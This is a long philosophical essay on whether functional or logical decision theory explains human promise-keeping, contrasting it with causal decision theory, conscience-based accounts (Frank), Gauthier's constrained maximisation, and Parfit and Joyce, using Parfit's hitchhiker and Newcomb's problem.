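Soares begins his argument in *Newcomblike problems are the norm* with an agent playing against an exact copy of itself. Each has a token to keep or give to the other, and both do better if both give than if both keep. An agent that follows CDT reasons that, whether agents of its type give or keep, it gains by keeping its own token. It overlooks that it is one of those agents, so its copy will do whatever it does. Soares thinks exact copies and perfect predictors only make this error easier to see, and that CDT goes wrong with people in the same way because it cannot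 represent that others already know something about what the agent will choose.

People constantly give each other information that helps predict what they will do. They form first impressions almost instantly, possibly even from photographs. They read posture, speech rhythm and microexpressions, notice routines, and like to get to know someone before hiring them or sharing a flat with them. When Soares worked at Google, he sometimes needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project. He met each of them and adapted his pitch to what he expected that person to like, so each lead was responding to a pitch that already depended on Soares's prediction of their response.

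Soares admits that these readings are often wrong, since con men can seem trustworthy and shy, honest people can seem shifty. He thinks a correlation with the truth is enough, provided that someone who was going to act differently would have leaked different information. He also admits that many leaks hardly affect anyone's payoffs, which seems true of the Google meetings.

### How CDT loses the job

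CDT does badly when an agent reasons that, whatever she has signalled so far, she now does best by acting selfishly. If she always reasons this way, she signals selfishness and people stop offering her opportunities. Soares gives the example of a job interview, in which the candidate's manner on arrival fixes the interviewer's attitude before the candidate acts.

| | Acts boldly | Acts timidly |
|---|---|---|
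| Looks confident | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Looks shy | −$10 | $0 |

The $100,000 is the value of the job, and the $10 is the cost of being laughed at. Once the interview has begun, acting timidly is never worse than acting boldly and may save $10, so a candidate who follows CDT and can't tell what the interviewer thinks acts timidly. But Soares stipulates that a candidate who knows she will be timid looks shy, and one who knows she will be bold looks confident, so boldness gets her $100,000 and timidity gets her nothing.

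The candidate in this example could have learned from a string of bad interviews that she always clams up, without knowing why. The strict view's point about decision procedures therefore doesn't undermine the example. Applying the lesson is harder. Soares describes two acquaintances who can't hold down jobs and blame bad luck rather than their own manner. Neither can behave unreliably while looking reliable. He thinks both would gain by becoming trustworthy, but he accepts that people can't suddenly do so.

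A defender of CDT can reply that the candidate should commit in advance. Soares agrees that she would, but says that she would then have to stop reasoning causally during the interview. She could keep reasoning causally, though, if she first promised to pay a friend $20 should she act timidly. Acting boldly would then be the better choice by CDT's own standard, however she looked. The reply helps only people who expect the interview and have a friend to make the promise to, and people often judge each other without warning.

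### A face she cannot control

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, calls the traveller's prediction of her own behaviour "helpless knowledge", because she can't keep it from showing in her face. In his version, the driver can also ask whether she has really thought it through, or is trying to think one thing now while knowing that she will think another later. These questions would expose a traveller who had made herself sincere only briefly.

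The argument holds even if she has no idea how she decides whether to pay her debts. As long as she expects to do what she will in fact do, and her face shows what she expects, she can't get the ride and keep the money. Her ignorance may even make this connection harder to break, since someone who understood exactly how her expectations showed on her face would be better able to interfere with it.

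Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* also replies to the objection that the traveller should control her face. If people could do this, and observers understood them well enough to foresee it, observers would stop treating faces as evidence, and the driver would have no reason to believe an honest-looking traveller. This reply works when the driver knows about the talent for bluffing, but a traveller with a rare and unsuspected talent could still fool him, and Yudkowsky's argument gives her no reason to pay.

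Other observers can predict a choice from the chooser's incentives, without reading a face. Arbital compares the traveller to a central bank that wants investors to believe it will never rescue a large bank that fails. Investors can work out from the directors' position that, when the failure comes, the directors will find a rescue far more convenient than keeping their word. The driver could predict the traveller in much the same way if he knew what the traveller cared about.

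The prediction doesn't have to be certain either. Yudkowsky thinks a driver who is fairly good at reading faces is enough, if the traveller values the change in her chance of survival at more than $1,000. How well real people read faces is an empirical question. In *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines a Newcomb predictor who is perfect 10% of the time and guesses at random otherwise. Taking one box still has the higher expected payoff, because a tenth of $1,000,000 is far more than $1,000. Critch applies this to opportunities offered on trust. The recipient's reason to honour that trust grows with the value of the opportunity and with how well the person offering it understood her.

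Critch's unusual explanation for why this works is that the person now deciding may be a figure in the truster's imagination, whose choice will determine whether the real person gets the opportunity. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a similar idea and rejects it as a general defence of taking one box, because it fails for agents who don't care about their copies and because a predictor may not use a simulation at all. The idea is especially hard to apply to a friend's rough impression of someone's character, which is hardly detailed enough to include a person who could wonder whether she is imagined.

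Soares offers a more general argument in notes to Carlsmith. The traveller can separate the case in which the driver reasoned correctly about her from the case in which he didn't. Everyone agrees that she should keep the money if he was wrong, and on how to weigh the two cases, so the theories can differ only about the case in which he was right. In that case, Soares says, a traveller who wouldn't pay would have died. Carlsmith doubted that a given level of accuracy can always be split into these two cases, and Soares agreed that it can't. For example, if 80% of passengers pay, a driver who picks up everyone will be right 80% of the time without reading anyone's face.

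### Omicron and the drawing

The notes respond to an essay in which Carlsmith argues that people can, in a sense, control things they have no causal influence over, including past events. His main example is an AI system and its perfect copy, in identical rooms far apart. Each has a whiteboard, and whatever one writes, the other writes too. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. Since they are bound to act alike, each will receive $1,000,000 if it sends $1,000,000. Carlsmith expects that small differences, such as different-colored hats, could stop the whiteboards from matching but would probably leave this simple choice closely correlated. He also says he feels most in control when the copy would follow any whim, and less so as the match becomes less complete.

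Soares replies that Carlsmith is thinking about the wrong thing. Others can share or model the piece of a person's reasoning that settles a simple problem, but nobody else shares the person's whole mind unless an exact duplicate exists. Soares compares this to two calculations. Someone uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the answer. Later, another person checks whether 1331 is prime, which involves the same division. It would be odd to attribute the bet to the longer calculation, because the bet depended only on the division. Soares thinks a person is like the longer calculation, and the reasoning that settles the simple problem is like the division.

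He then introduces Omicron, Omega's little sister. Omicron can't predict what someone will draw, since that may depend on a passing thought or the feel of the wind, but she can easily predict whether the same person will take one box, because that choice doesn't depend on such details. A weak predictor can therefore model the reasoning that matters while knowing very little about the person.

Soares thinks predictors like Omicron are much more common in real life than predictors who could foretell the drawing. He imagines himself and Carlsmith in a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. Both would recognise the game, do the same short calculation and go for the stag. But if they each had to draw something to make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical drawings, they would almost certainly fail to match.

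The best reply to the strict view from Soares and Yudkowsky's side is that a person may be unable to describe most of what goes on in her mind, but a simple problem may not involve most of it. If the traveller's choice in town depends only on the thought "he saved my life, and he did it because I would pay", she can state the reasoning behind it, and the driver may be able to guess it too.

But Soares limits this reply. He says he now decides by a simple rule, which he reached after a long period of reflection. People who are still torn between CDT and LDT decide in a messier way, drawing on their personalities and on arguments they have just heard. For them, he says, "their decision algorithm" and "them" mean nearly the same thing. A traveller who has never heard of decision theory and is unsure whether she would pay is probably more like these people than like Soares. Omicron would find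 her harder to predict, and she would find it harder to say what her choice depends on. The reply fits people who have already adopted a firm rule, even if it is an ordinary one, such as paying one's debts, that doesn't come from decision theory.

### Without anyone's source code

Computer programs can have far better grounds for cooperating than people do. Arbital describes a program called FairBot, which plays the prisoner's dilemma by reading its opponent's code. It cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate even if they use different proof systems. People have only probabilistic beliefs about each other's decision-making. Arbital concedes that this makes cooperation much harder for them, and that nobody has yet formally analysed the prisoner's dilemma with such beliefs within LDT.

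Arbital recommends including uncertainty about whether the players reason alike in the calculation. Suppose two players get 100 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 101 and leaves the other with nothing. Even a small chance that the two reason alike might be enough to justify cooperating. If mutual cooperation had a smaller advantage over mutual defection, a loose resemblance between people may give them very little reason to cooperate.

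The writer Douglas Hofstadter tried a version of the dilemma on twenty friends, who couldn't communicate. A cooperator would get $3 from every other cooperator and nothing from the defectors. A defector would get $5 from every cooperator and $1 from every other defector. Five of the first seven friends to reply defected, as did 14 of all twenty, which is almost the same proportion. Hofstadter could forecast the group from a few of its members because people facing the same puzzle tend to respond to similar pressures.

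Yet that resemblance was too weak to make cooperation worthwhile. Arbital estimates that each of the first seven could treat the choices of about two of the remaining thirteen as changing with hers, and that even four would have been too few. With 14 defectors, each of them earned 6 × $5 + 13 × $1 = $43. A defector would have done better by switching only if at least nine others had switched with her, since nine would have brought her earnings to 15 × $3 = $45. Arbital considers voting a more promising case, because many people may think alike.

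### An ideal and a rule of thumb

A milder version of the view treats LDT as an ideal from which people can draw practical rules. Arbital says that humans follow neither CDT nor LDT, but suggests that LDT may still explain promise-keeping and honourable behaviour with one simple principle, where CDT needs a separate patch for each kind of commitment.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposes such a rule in *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016). He says he chooses by comparing the consequences of his options, but when he imagines picking an option, he pretends that this makes everyone know he is the kind of person who picks it. If he is tempted to pass on a secret, he considers what would have happened if the person who told him had known he would, in which case he would usually never have heard the secret. Under this rule, as under Schwarz's proposal, a person imagines being a different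 kind of agent, so she doesn't have to know her own decision procedure.

People form expectations about Christiano from their experience of him and of similar people, his reputation, his words and body language, and thinking about what he might do. He argues that each of these gives him some reason to act with integrity. Since together they account for all the trust he receives, he can decide as if people knew his choice in advance, though he knows that choices don't really send information into the past.

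That step is weaker than it looks, because much of the trust in a person comes from her past behavior, which her present choice can't change. Christiano counts this trust because her choice will affect what people expect of her in future, but that is ordinary causal reasoning that a follower of CDT could accept. It gives much less reason to a traveller who will never see the driver again and whom nobody in town knows. Christiano says that only some of his reasons depend on updateless decision theory.

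Christiano argues that Bob can still have reason to behave well when cheating would probably go unnoticed. If Alice has a 5% chance of catching Bob behaving badly, rather than a 50% chance, she may react about ten times as strongly when she does catch him. Her reaction has to be stronger to deter him if she rarely catches him, and she has less other evidence of how he acts when he thinks nobody will know. Christiano also values the rule's simplicity, since working out exactly when one can get away with something takes effort and makes one a worse partner.

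He doesn't apply the rule everywhere. If he and a friend were each trying to name the same number between 1 and 20, he wouldn't expect choosing 17 to help them win by making his friend know he was the sort of person who picks 17. In a comment six years later, he still broadly endorsed the rule but had less confidence in the arguments around it, and he was more willing to value integrity for reasons other than its consequences. The rule is a sensible rule of thumb, but the usefulness of a rule drawn from LDT is weak evidence that LDT correctly describes the situation of the person using it, especially when CDT supports most of the same behaviour.

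### Would the signal have been different?

Soares's argument depends on his condition that someone who was going to act differently would have leaked different information. An early reader of his essay objected that a correlation between signal and choice isn't enough, because the smoking lesion problem has one too. A scan for the lesion would predict who smokes, yet FDT advises smoking. Soares has to show that the signal would change if the person's disposition did, and several of his examples don't show this. For example, a stranger might distrust a woman because of her photograph, but the photograph would have looked the same whatever she was later going to decide about a debt.

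The traveller's face can meet Soares's condition, because it may show the result of reasoning that she will repeat in town. A photograph doesn't show such a result, and neither does a firm handshake, unless the person's expectation about the choice affects her grip.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes ways a Newcomb predictor might work without running or representing the agent's decision procedure. She might rely on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She might go by the agent's past behaviour, or paint the transparent box his favourite colour because he will struggle not to pick it up. MacAskill concludes that FDT would treat the link between prediction and choice in these cases as a statistical regularity and recommend taking both boxes. He thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT would agree with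 CDT in most versions of the problem it was meant to solve.

Demski, replying to MacAskill, suggests that some of these links may be partly logical. Perhaps a tenth of Scots heard a certain fairy tale as children, and it shaped how they think about such choices. If one of them supposes that she chooses differently, she may have to suppose that the others do too. But a shift among a tenth of Scots might not change the prediction. Demski accepts that FDT may recommend taking both boxes against very weak predictors, and doubts that its defenders should want anything else.

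*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* concedes even more. It defends a modified FDT under which an agent departs from CDT only when she can find and use a reliable match between her own choices and some other process. She takes one box if the predictor simulates her, but both if the prediction is based on her nationality or a gene. In the case closest to ordinary life, the predictor is a perceptive person with a good instinct for what others will do. This person's forecast does have a real connection to the agent's reasoning, but instinct is limited, so the agent should usually take both boxes and expect the predictor to foresee it. If that is correct, Soares is right that people constantly predict one another but wrong about how often this should change what they choose.

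The driver is a better case for Soares than the perceptive stranger, because he questions the traveller about the choice she will face and watches her answer. But some hours pass between her answer and her choice. Suppose that in town she hears a clever argument for keeping the money that had never occurred to her. Her face in the desert couldn't have reflected her response to an argument she hadn't heard, so it seems that she could act on it without changing anything the driver saw. A defender of LDT can answer that her weakness for such arguments was already part of her, and that the driver was probing for it when he asked if she had thought things through. That may be true, but then the driver must be able to read from her face how firmly she will hold to her intention as well as what the intention is.

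*Pragmatic FDT* also considers what a human traveller could do to change her expression. She may not be able to look fully trustworthy at will, but she may be able to become genuinely willing to pay by concentrating on her gratitude to the driver. Her expression would then change because her intention had changed, and if the gratitude lasted until she reached town, she would pay him without having to think about her decision procedure.

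## The case that conscience and character explain the human examples

Explaining why a traveller pays the driver out of gratitude, or because she would be ashamed not to, doesn't seem to require a new theory of choice. People kept promises to strangers long before anyone had thought of FDT, and many of its critics think the older explanations are good enough, though they have different ones in mind. Some say a person with a conscience wants to pay, so paying is the option she likes best. The philosopher David Gauthier thought paying could be rational even for someone who would rather keep the money, provided it had been rational for her to become a person who pays. Parfit and Joyce thought it could be sensible to become such a person and still irrational, by the standard of self-interest, to hand over the money.

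These claims are easy to confuse because a sensible person may well pay under all of them. They differ about a traveller who reaches town and finds that she doesn't care about the driver at all.

### A conscience that shows

The economist Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked whether a purely self-interested person would want a conscience. In his example, a blush can embarrass a liar by giving away the lie, but a reputation for blushing is very useful to someone who needs other people's trust. Frank was interested in situations where people gain by binding themselves to do something that will look unattractive when the time comes. The traveller in the desert is in such a situation.

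In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), Frank argued that emotions bind people to their commitments. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins 2012) describes how guilt restrains people from cheating when calculation favours it, and how anger makes them punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by it. Frank began the book with a massacre from the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys, two American families. As Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* explains, the killings were self-defeating because they led to revenge on the killers, and a purely rational person would not have pursued the feud. But most people would rather not injure a family that will avenge any injury, however much it harms itself by doing so.

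Suppose the traveller would give $1,500 to avoid the guilt of cheating the driver. Once in town, she would rather pay him $1,000 than feel that guilt, so she pays. CDT and EDT both recommend this, because the guilt would be a consequence of refusing. She only has to know that she would feel terrible, and most people have some experience of that. She doesn't need to consider what the driver would have foreseen or have a description of her own decision procedure.

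Frank also wanted to explain why honest people and cheats exist side by side. In his book, pairs of people meet to do business. If both cooperate, each earns 4, and if both cheat, each earns 2. A cheat who meets a cooperator earns 6 and leaves her with nothing. If nobody could tell the two types apart, cheats would always earn more and conscience would die out. If everyone could tell at a glance, cooperators would deal only with each other and earn 4, while cheats would have to deal with each other and earn 2.

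The realistic case is in between. Suppose that examining a stranger carefully enough to tell whether he is a cooperator lowers one's payoff by 1. A cooperator who does this earns 4 − 1 = 3. If she trusts everyone instead, she earns on average 4 times the share of cooperators in the population, which is also 3 when three quarters of people cooperate. When the share is lower than that, cooperators examine strangers and earn more than cheats. When it is higher, they stop examining strangers, and cheats earn more. The population therefore settles at about three cooperators for every cheat.

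This model depends on honesty leaving signs that are hard to fake, an assumption Frank later tested in the laboratory. It also depends on what kind of game people are playing. According to *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004), emotions can work as commitment devices in assurance games but not in prisoner's dilemmas, and Frank's thesis survives only with drastic changes to its game theory and psychology. In an assurance game, such as the stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. Someone who would feel worse after exploiting a partner than after cooperating has the preferences of a player in an assurance game, even if the monetary payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If anything, this criticism helps the use of conscience against FDT, because it means that guilt changes what a person wants, not how she chooses.

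### New wants or a new way of choosing

SilasBarta, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, used a similar story about evolution to argue for the opposite conclusion. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* gives a version of the hitchhiker's problem in which Omega finds the traveller dying and rescues her only if it predicts that she will give it one cent afterwards. The two never speak. Anyone who survives must be the kind of person who pays for a benefit she has already received. SilasBarta calls such a situation a Parfitian filter, because only people with a certain disposition survive it.

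He thinks natural selection is a filter of this kind. Parents sacrifice a great deal to look after their children, and parents who didn't have this tendency left fewer descendants. One explanation is that parents value their children's welfare as well as their own. Another, which SilasBarta admits is disturbing, is that parents value only themselves but have a decision theory that had to get through the filter. Parents would behave the same either way. He prefers the second explanation because it makes fewer assumptions. Both assume that the parents' way of choosing survived selection, but the first also assumes that they care about somebody else.

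SilasBarta uses the same idea to develop a theory of moral feeling. He draws on Drescher, who argued that people tend to call an act ethical when the reason for it is its link to what similar people would do, and selfish when the only reason is what the act will cause. SilasBarta applies this to experiments in which subjects judged an act to be wrong even though the experimenters had removed every bad consequence from the story. The subjects stuck to their judgement but said they couldn't explain it. The philosopher Joshua Greene took this as a sign of bad reasoning. SilasBarta suggests that the subjects may have been responding to a benefit that can't be found among the act's future consequences, through an instinct much older than anyone's ability to explain it.

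A commenter replied that evolution more probably left people with an ordinary, nearly rational way of choosing and adjusted what they want. It also made them bad liars and gave them a dislike of breaking promises. In the hitchhiker's problem, the traveller promises to pay, the driver judges from her body language that she is probably sincere, and in town she pays because breaking her word would bother her more than losing the money. The commenter argued similarly about the prisoner's dilemma. If people hate informing on their friends, years in prison are only part of their payoff, so a table that lists only the years describes a different game. The commenter allowed that AI systems might need a new decision theory, but held that human morality does not require one.

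SilasBarta's argument from simplicity is weak here. People report feeling guilt and affection, and act on them in many situations where nobody has predicted anything, so using them to explain hitchhikers' behavior adds no new assumptions. His price of one cent doesn't help him either, since a person might give up a cent out of politeness.

The two explanations also predict different behaviour in some cases. Suppose the traveller learns in town that this driver picks up everyone he finds and never looks at their faces. Her ride then didn't depend on what she would do, so a selfish follower of FDT keeps the money. But she did promise, and the man did save her life, so a person with an ordinary conscience still feels that she owes him $1,000. Most people would probably follow their conscience here, although neither writer had experimental evidence. If so, gratitude and promising explain more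 of what people do than a hidden sensitivity to predictors. SilasBarta could answer that evolution gave people a crude instinct that can't tell one driver from another, but an instinct to repay anyone who helps is very hard to distinguish from a conscience.

### Gauthier's translucent people

Frank's account does not cover a traveller without a conscience, such as the selfish one in the standard version of the problem. Gauthier wanted to show that even she could have a reason to pay.

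In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever is best for him at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people whom she expects to cooperate, even when she could do better by cheating them, and protects herself against everyone else. Gauthier concluded, in the words of Edward McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, that "under certain conditions it is rational" to have the constrained maximiser's disposition. In the philosopher Joe Mintoff's summary, the conditions are that other people are sufficiently cooperative and know enough about how each person is disposed to behave.

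Constrained maximisers would do better than cheats if people were transparent, because they would recognise one another every time, but worse if people were opaque. Gauthier thought that real people are translucent, meaning that others can detect their intentions more often than chance but not always, and he worked out how translucent they need to be for constrained maximisers to do better.

He scaled the payoffs so that exploiting someone is worth 1 and being the victim is worth 0. Mutual cooperation is worth *u″* to each person and mutual non-cooperation is worth *u′*, with 1 > *u″* > *u′* > 0. Three probabilities then matter:

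- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will fail to recognise him while he recognises her, so that he exploits her.
- *r* is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

Both kinds of people start from *u′*, which is what they get when nobody cooperates. A constrained maximiser meets another of her kind and cooperates with probability *rp*, which gains her *u″* − *u′*. She meets a cheat who takes advantage of her with probability (1 − *r*)*q*, which loses her *u′*. Her expected payoff is

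$$u' + rp\,(u''-u') - (1-r)\,q\,u'$$

A straightforward maximiser does better than *u′* only when he manages to exploit someone, which happens with probability *rq* and gains him 1 − *u′*. His expected payoff is

$$u' + rq\,(1-u')$$

Setting the first expression greater than the second, cancelling *u′*, and dividing by *rq*(*u″* − *u′*) gives Gauthier's condition:

$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{1-u'}{u''-u'} + \frac{(1-r)\,u'}{r\,(u''-u')}$$

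The first term on the right is the ratio of a cheat's gain from exploiting someone to a cooperator's gain from cooperating, and it is always greater than 1. The second term is the loss from living among cheats, which grows as honest people become rarer.

Dividing the payoffs in Frank's example by six gives *u″* = 2/3 and *u′* = 1/3. If *r* = 1/2, the first term is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2 and the second is (1/6)/(1/6) = 1, so *p*/*q* must be more than 3. Constrained maximisers must therefore be more than three times as likely to cooperate when they meet each other as to be exploited when they meet a cheat. If they cooperate in two thirds of their meetings with each other and are exploited in one fifth of their meetings with cheats, the ratio is 3.33, and they earn 0.411 on average against the cheats' 0.400. If they are exploited in a quarter of their meetings with cheats, the ratio falls to 2.67 and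 the cheats earn more, 0.417 against 0.403. When constrained maximisers make up only a tenth of the population, the ratio must be more than 11.

On this account, whether honesty benefits someone depends partly on the people around them. Gauthier's people face each other as equals in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas the traveller stands to gain her life for a fare worth a thousandth of it, so the driver doesn't need to judge honesty nearly as well for it to benefit her. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass later developed a more general model of translucent players.

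Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improved the calculation by allowing for accidental exploitation and working out the limits on the possible values of *p* and *q*. He still found a fault in Gauthier's argument, which is that the argument can work for one person joining a population of people who simply follow a rule, but Gauthier meant it for a population in which everyone chooses rationally. The formula treats *r* as given, but if everyone is deciding what kind of person to be, *r* depends on what they all decide.

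Many critics also doubted that people could adopt a disposition in the way Gauthier needed. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) calls this the part of his programme that readers doubted most, and notes that Gauthier never specified a mechanism for it. By 2013 he had given up the idea that rational agents would constrain themselves in this way.

Even if the formula is right, it only compares how well two kinds of people do over many meetings. It doesn't follow that an honest person acts rationally on a particular occasion when she could get away with keeping the money. Gauthier needed a further principle, that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. That principle is already a large departure from CDT. Someone who accepts it judges the traveller's payment by asking what kind of person it was best for her to be, which is close to asking what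 policy she should follow. Gauthier's argument therefore fits poorly with the claim that the human examples need no new theory. It does have one advantage over FDT, which is that his traveller needs to know her own character only in broad terms.

### Wishing to be Irene

Parfit rejected Gauthier's principle, using an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens the safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while. Threats no longer have any effect on him, and the robber can see it. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man says and does under its influence is still irrational.

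Parfit's verdict on the stranded driver follows the same pattern, and he saw no contradiction in it. A theory of self-interest can imply that people would be better off if they were not always disposed to follow it, just as a person who wants to fall asleep may do better by not trying.

Joyce uses a similar distinction to defend Rachel, who took the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem and found the other box empty. Arbital quotes her conversation with Irene, who left the $1,000 behind and became rich. Irene asks Rachel whether she doesn't wish she were the type to refuse the money. Rachel can admit that she does, because then the million would have been there. But Joyce writes that she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Rachel would also have taken the extra $1,000 if she had been in Irene's place, with a million dollars already in the account.

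On this view, the predictor rewards people who are disposed to make a mistake. Arbital objects that the predictor doesn't care how anyone reasons. If someone hit followers of CDT on the head with a sledgehammer whatever they chose, their injuries would be no argument against the theory. But the predictor fills the box for anyone who will take only that box, even if she chooses it because it comes first in the alphabet, so Rachel could have had the million by choosing differently for any reason.

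This is a good answer to the complaint that the predictor has a grudge against CDT, but Joyce's point doesn't depend on that complaint. Rachel agrees that people who refuse the money get rich. She denies that this is a reason for her to refuse it once the contents of the box are settled. The predictor's indifference to her motives doesn't change what is in the box.

Arbital's other objection is harder to answer. Before the predictor arrives, a follower of CDT would pay $100 for an armed assistant who will shoot her if she takes both boxes. She would later pay another $100 to send the assistant away if she unexpectedly got the chance. Parfit could reply that each payment was the best thing she could do at the time. That's true, but she has spent $200 and taken both boxes, and she could see from the beginning that she would want to undo whatever she arranged. A person with a conscience doesn't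 have this problem. She is willing to pay the driver both in the desert and in town, because she cares about the same thing throughout.

### The leg and the ride

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, sides with Parfit and Joyce. He argues that a decision theory is a theory of which acts are rational, not of which disposition is best to have or how best to program an AI. He concedes that something like FDT might describe the dispositions people would want. For example, it would be better to be someone who never gives in to blackmail, if blackmailers can tell. But once the blackmail letter has arrived and $100 would save your reputation, he thinks the rational thing is to pay.

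Bentham's Bulldog gives a case with the same structure as the hitchhiker's. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time will wake you only if he expects that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. You wake up, and thirty years pass. A follower of FDT has to cut off the leg, since a person who wouldn't do so would probably still be asleep. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is crazy, because you are already awake whether or not you cut off your leg.

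The traveller in town is in much the same position as the sleeper. She is safe, her rescuer acted on a forecast of what she would do, and only the payment remains. But the sleeper made no promise and nobody would benefit from the loss of his leg, so keeping it would hardly trouble his conscience. Someone who thinks that the traveller should pay and the sleeper should keep his leg is probably influenced by the promise and the driver's kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares suggested a similar reason why many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes.

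The comparison is imperfect, because losing a leg is much worse than losing $1,000 and people may recoil from the injury. A defender of FDT can also insist that thirty years of life are worth a leg. But the size of the bargain is irrelevant to someone who thinks only present consequences count.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply from the same year, defends FDT by its results. Bentham's Bulldog had pointed out that one can invent problems in which FDT does badly, such as one where a predictor gives $1,000,000 to anybody who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The reply answers that an FDT agent who knew about this prize would take both boxes and do well. The prize hurts FDT only if the predictor tests a simulated agent who doesn't know about it. For every such problem, one can also invent an opposite one that rewards people who would take one box, so the two cancel out. FDT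 does well in many of the remaining problems, where agents know their situation and nobody rewards or punishes them for their theory itself.

The two kinds of trick cancel out only if they deserve equal weight, which is an assumption. The reply's argument from ordinary life is stronger. Like Soares, it points out that people constantly reveal how they will behave, sometimes by publishing long blog posts about it. It argues that followers of CDT and EDT have no good general way to commit themselves in advance, and that this is the decision problem people face most often. It also suggests that Bentham's Bulldog would probably pay the driver himself, for reasons that CDT doesn't capture well.

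But if he would pay because he would feel rotten otherwise, CDT can account for his reasons. One commenter similarly says that people get a warm feeling from doing their part by voting, and that economists can count this feeling as one of the effects of voting.

Another commenter doubts that commitment is the right word for what humans do. Someone can resolve tonight to wash the dishes tomorrow, but tomorrow she still has to decide whether to wash them, and her resolution is only advice from her past self. This is a fair description of people, but it doesn't count against FDT in particular. In town, a follower of FDT works the problem out again and finds the same reason to pay, without feeling bound by what she decided in the desert. The commenter's point is a bigger problem for Gauthier, who needed a disposition that would hold even when the person who had it could see that acting against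 it was better for her.

A third commenter observed that a follower of FDT would give $50 for a temporary false belief that she was going to pay the driver $100. The driver responds to what she expects to do, so a cheap false expectation would work as well as an honest one. A woman with a conscience might not pay for the false belief, and if she did, she would probably feel guilty about the driver afterwards.

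### Selfish and already in town

These theories, then, agree that most people should pay the driver. Most people would feel bad about cheating him, and any theory that takes account of their feelings will recommend paying. The theories disagree about a selfish person who wouldn't feel bad. She is at the cash machine, the driver can't make her pay, and she will never see him again. The question is whether the fact that she would have died if she had been going to refuse gives her a reason to pay now.

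Yudkowsky and Soares think it gives her a reason to pay. Gauthier thought so too, as long as paying belonged to a disposition it was in her interest to have. Parfit, Joyce and Bentham's Bulldog think it gives her no reason, however lucky she was to be someone the driver would believe. Frank's work doesn't settle the question, because it explains why few people are like her, not what she should do.

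A commenter on the 2026 reply tried to reconcile the two sides by suggesting that they are answering different questions. On this view, CDT picks out the most rational act in a given situation, while theories like FDT pick out the most rational procedure across all situations, so a rational procedure can sometimes produce an irrational act. Parfit said roughly the same about the robber. The distinction resolves some of the disagreement, particularly for a programmer who is designing an agent and never faces the choice at the cash machine. It doesn't help the traveller, because she can only do one thing with the money and wants to know which answer to act on.

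Conscience is a convincing explanation of why real people pay, and it requires much less of them than FDT does. But they still have to predict their own feelings, and a traveller who was certain in the desert that cheating would make her miserable may find in town that she can live with it easily.

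## How people know what they will do

A traveller may expect to pay the driver because she has looked at her record and seen that she repays most of her debts and felt awful the one time she didn't. Or she may expect to pay because she asked herself whether she should, concluded that she should, and decided to do it.

The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, illustrates the difference between predicting and deciding with someone playing a match. The player might predict that she will lose because she has evidence that her opponent is better, or she might decide to lose on purpose because something seems to her to make losing worthwhile. Either way she expects to lose, but her prediction answers the question of whether she will lose, which anyone can ask, while her decision answers the question of whether to lose, which only she can settle.

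Predicting what you will do can't replace deciding to do it. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who have put a chip in a man's brain and tell him they will make him go for a walk at lunchtime. He believes them, but this belief doesn't make him walk. For him to walk intentionally, they have to make him decide to walk, and he will then do it for reasons that seem to him to favour walking.

Many philosophers have concluded that a person can't predict and decide the same thing from the same point of view. Hieronymi disagrees. Suppose a friend who knows her well tells her that she will adopt a child. She trusts the friend and believes the prediction, though she hasn't decided and doesn't yet see the reasons the way her friend expects she will. As she comes to see them that way, she becomes more confident in the prediction.

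She thinks the mistake is to confuse what is certain with what no decision can change. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a terminal illness whatever they do, so the outcome is uncertain even though no decision can change it. Someone with a wonderful job offer may be certain that they will accept it, but they will only have the job if they decide to take it. This helps answer Rachel, who thought she might as well take the extra $1,000 because her type was already fixed. Knowing what she will choose doesn't show that the choice makes no difference, though it also doesn't show that the choice affects what is in the box.

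A problem arises when someone has good reasons to do something but the evidence suggests they won't. Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in this literature, has every reason to write a review and excellent evidence that he won't. Hieronymi describes him as unable to count on his later self. He can make a side bet that he will finish or turn the review down. The traveller stranded in the desert has nobody to bet with, and she will die if she turns down the ride.

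### What the traveller can decide in the desert

The driver wants the traveller to say now whether she will pay in a few hours. She can try to answer by deciding to pay, but she needs a reason to pay. The ride gives her a reason to be someone who will pay, but she will already have had it by the time she pays. Parfit's traveller never does what he believes will be worse for him, so he finds no reason to pay when he thinks about it in the desert. He is left with the evidence about himself, all of which suggests that he won't pay.

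A grateful woman finds a reason to pay, because she thinks she will owe the driver something. A follower of FDT also finds one, because she treats the rescue as depending on her answer. Both can reach "I will pay" by deciding, without first studying their past behavior, but they need to be right that they will act on the same reasons in town.

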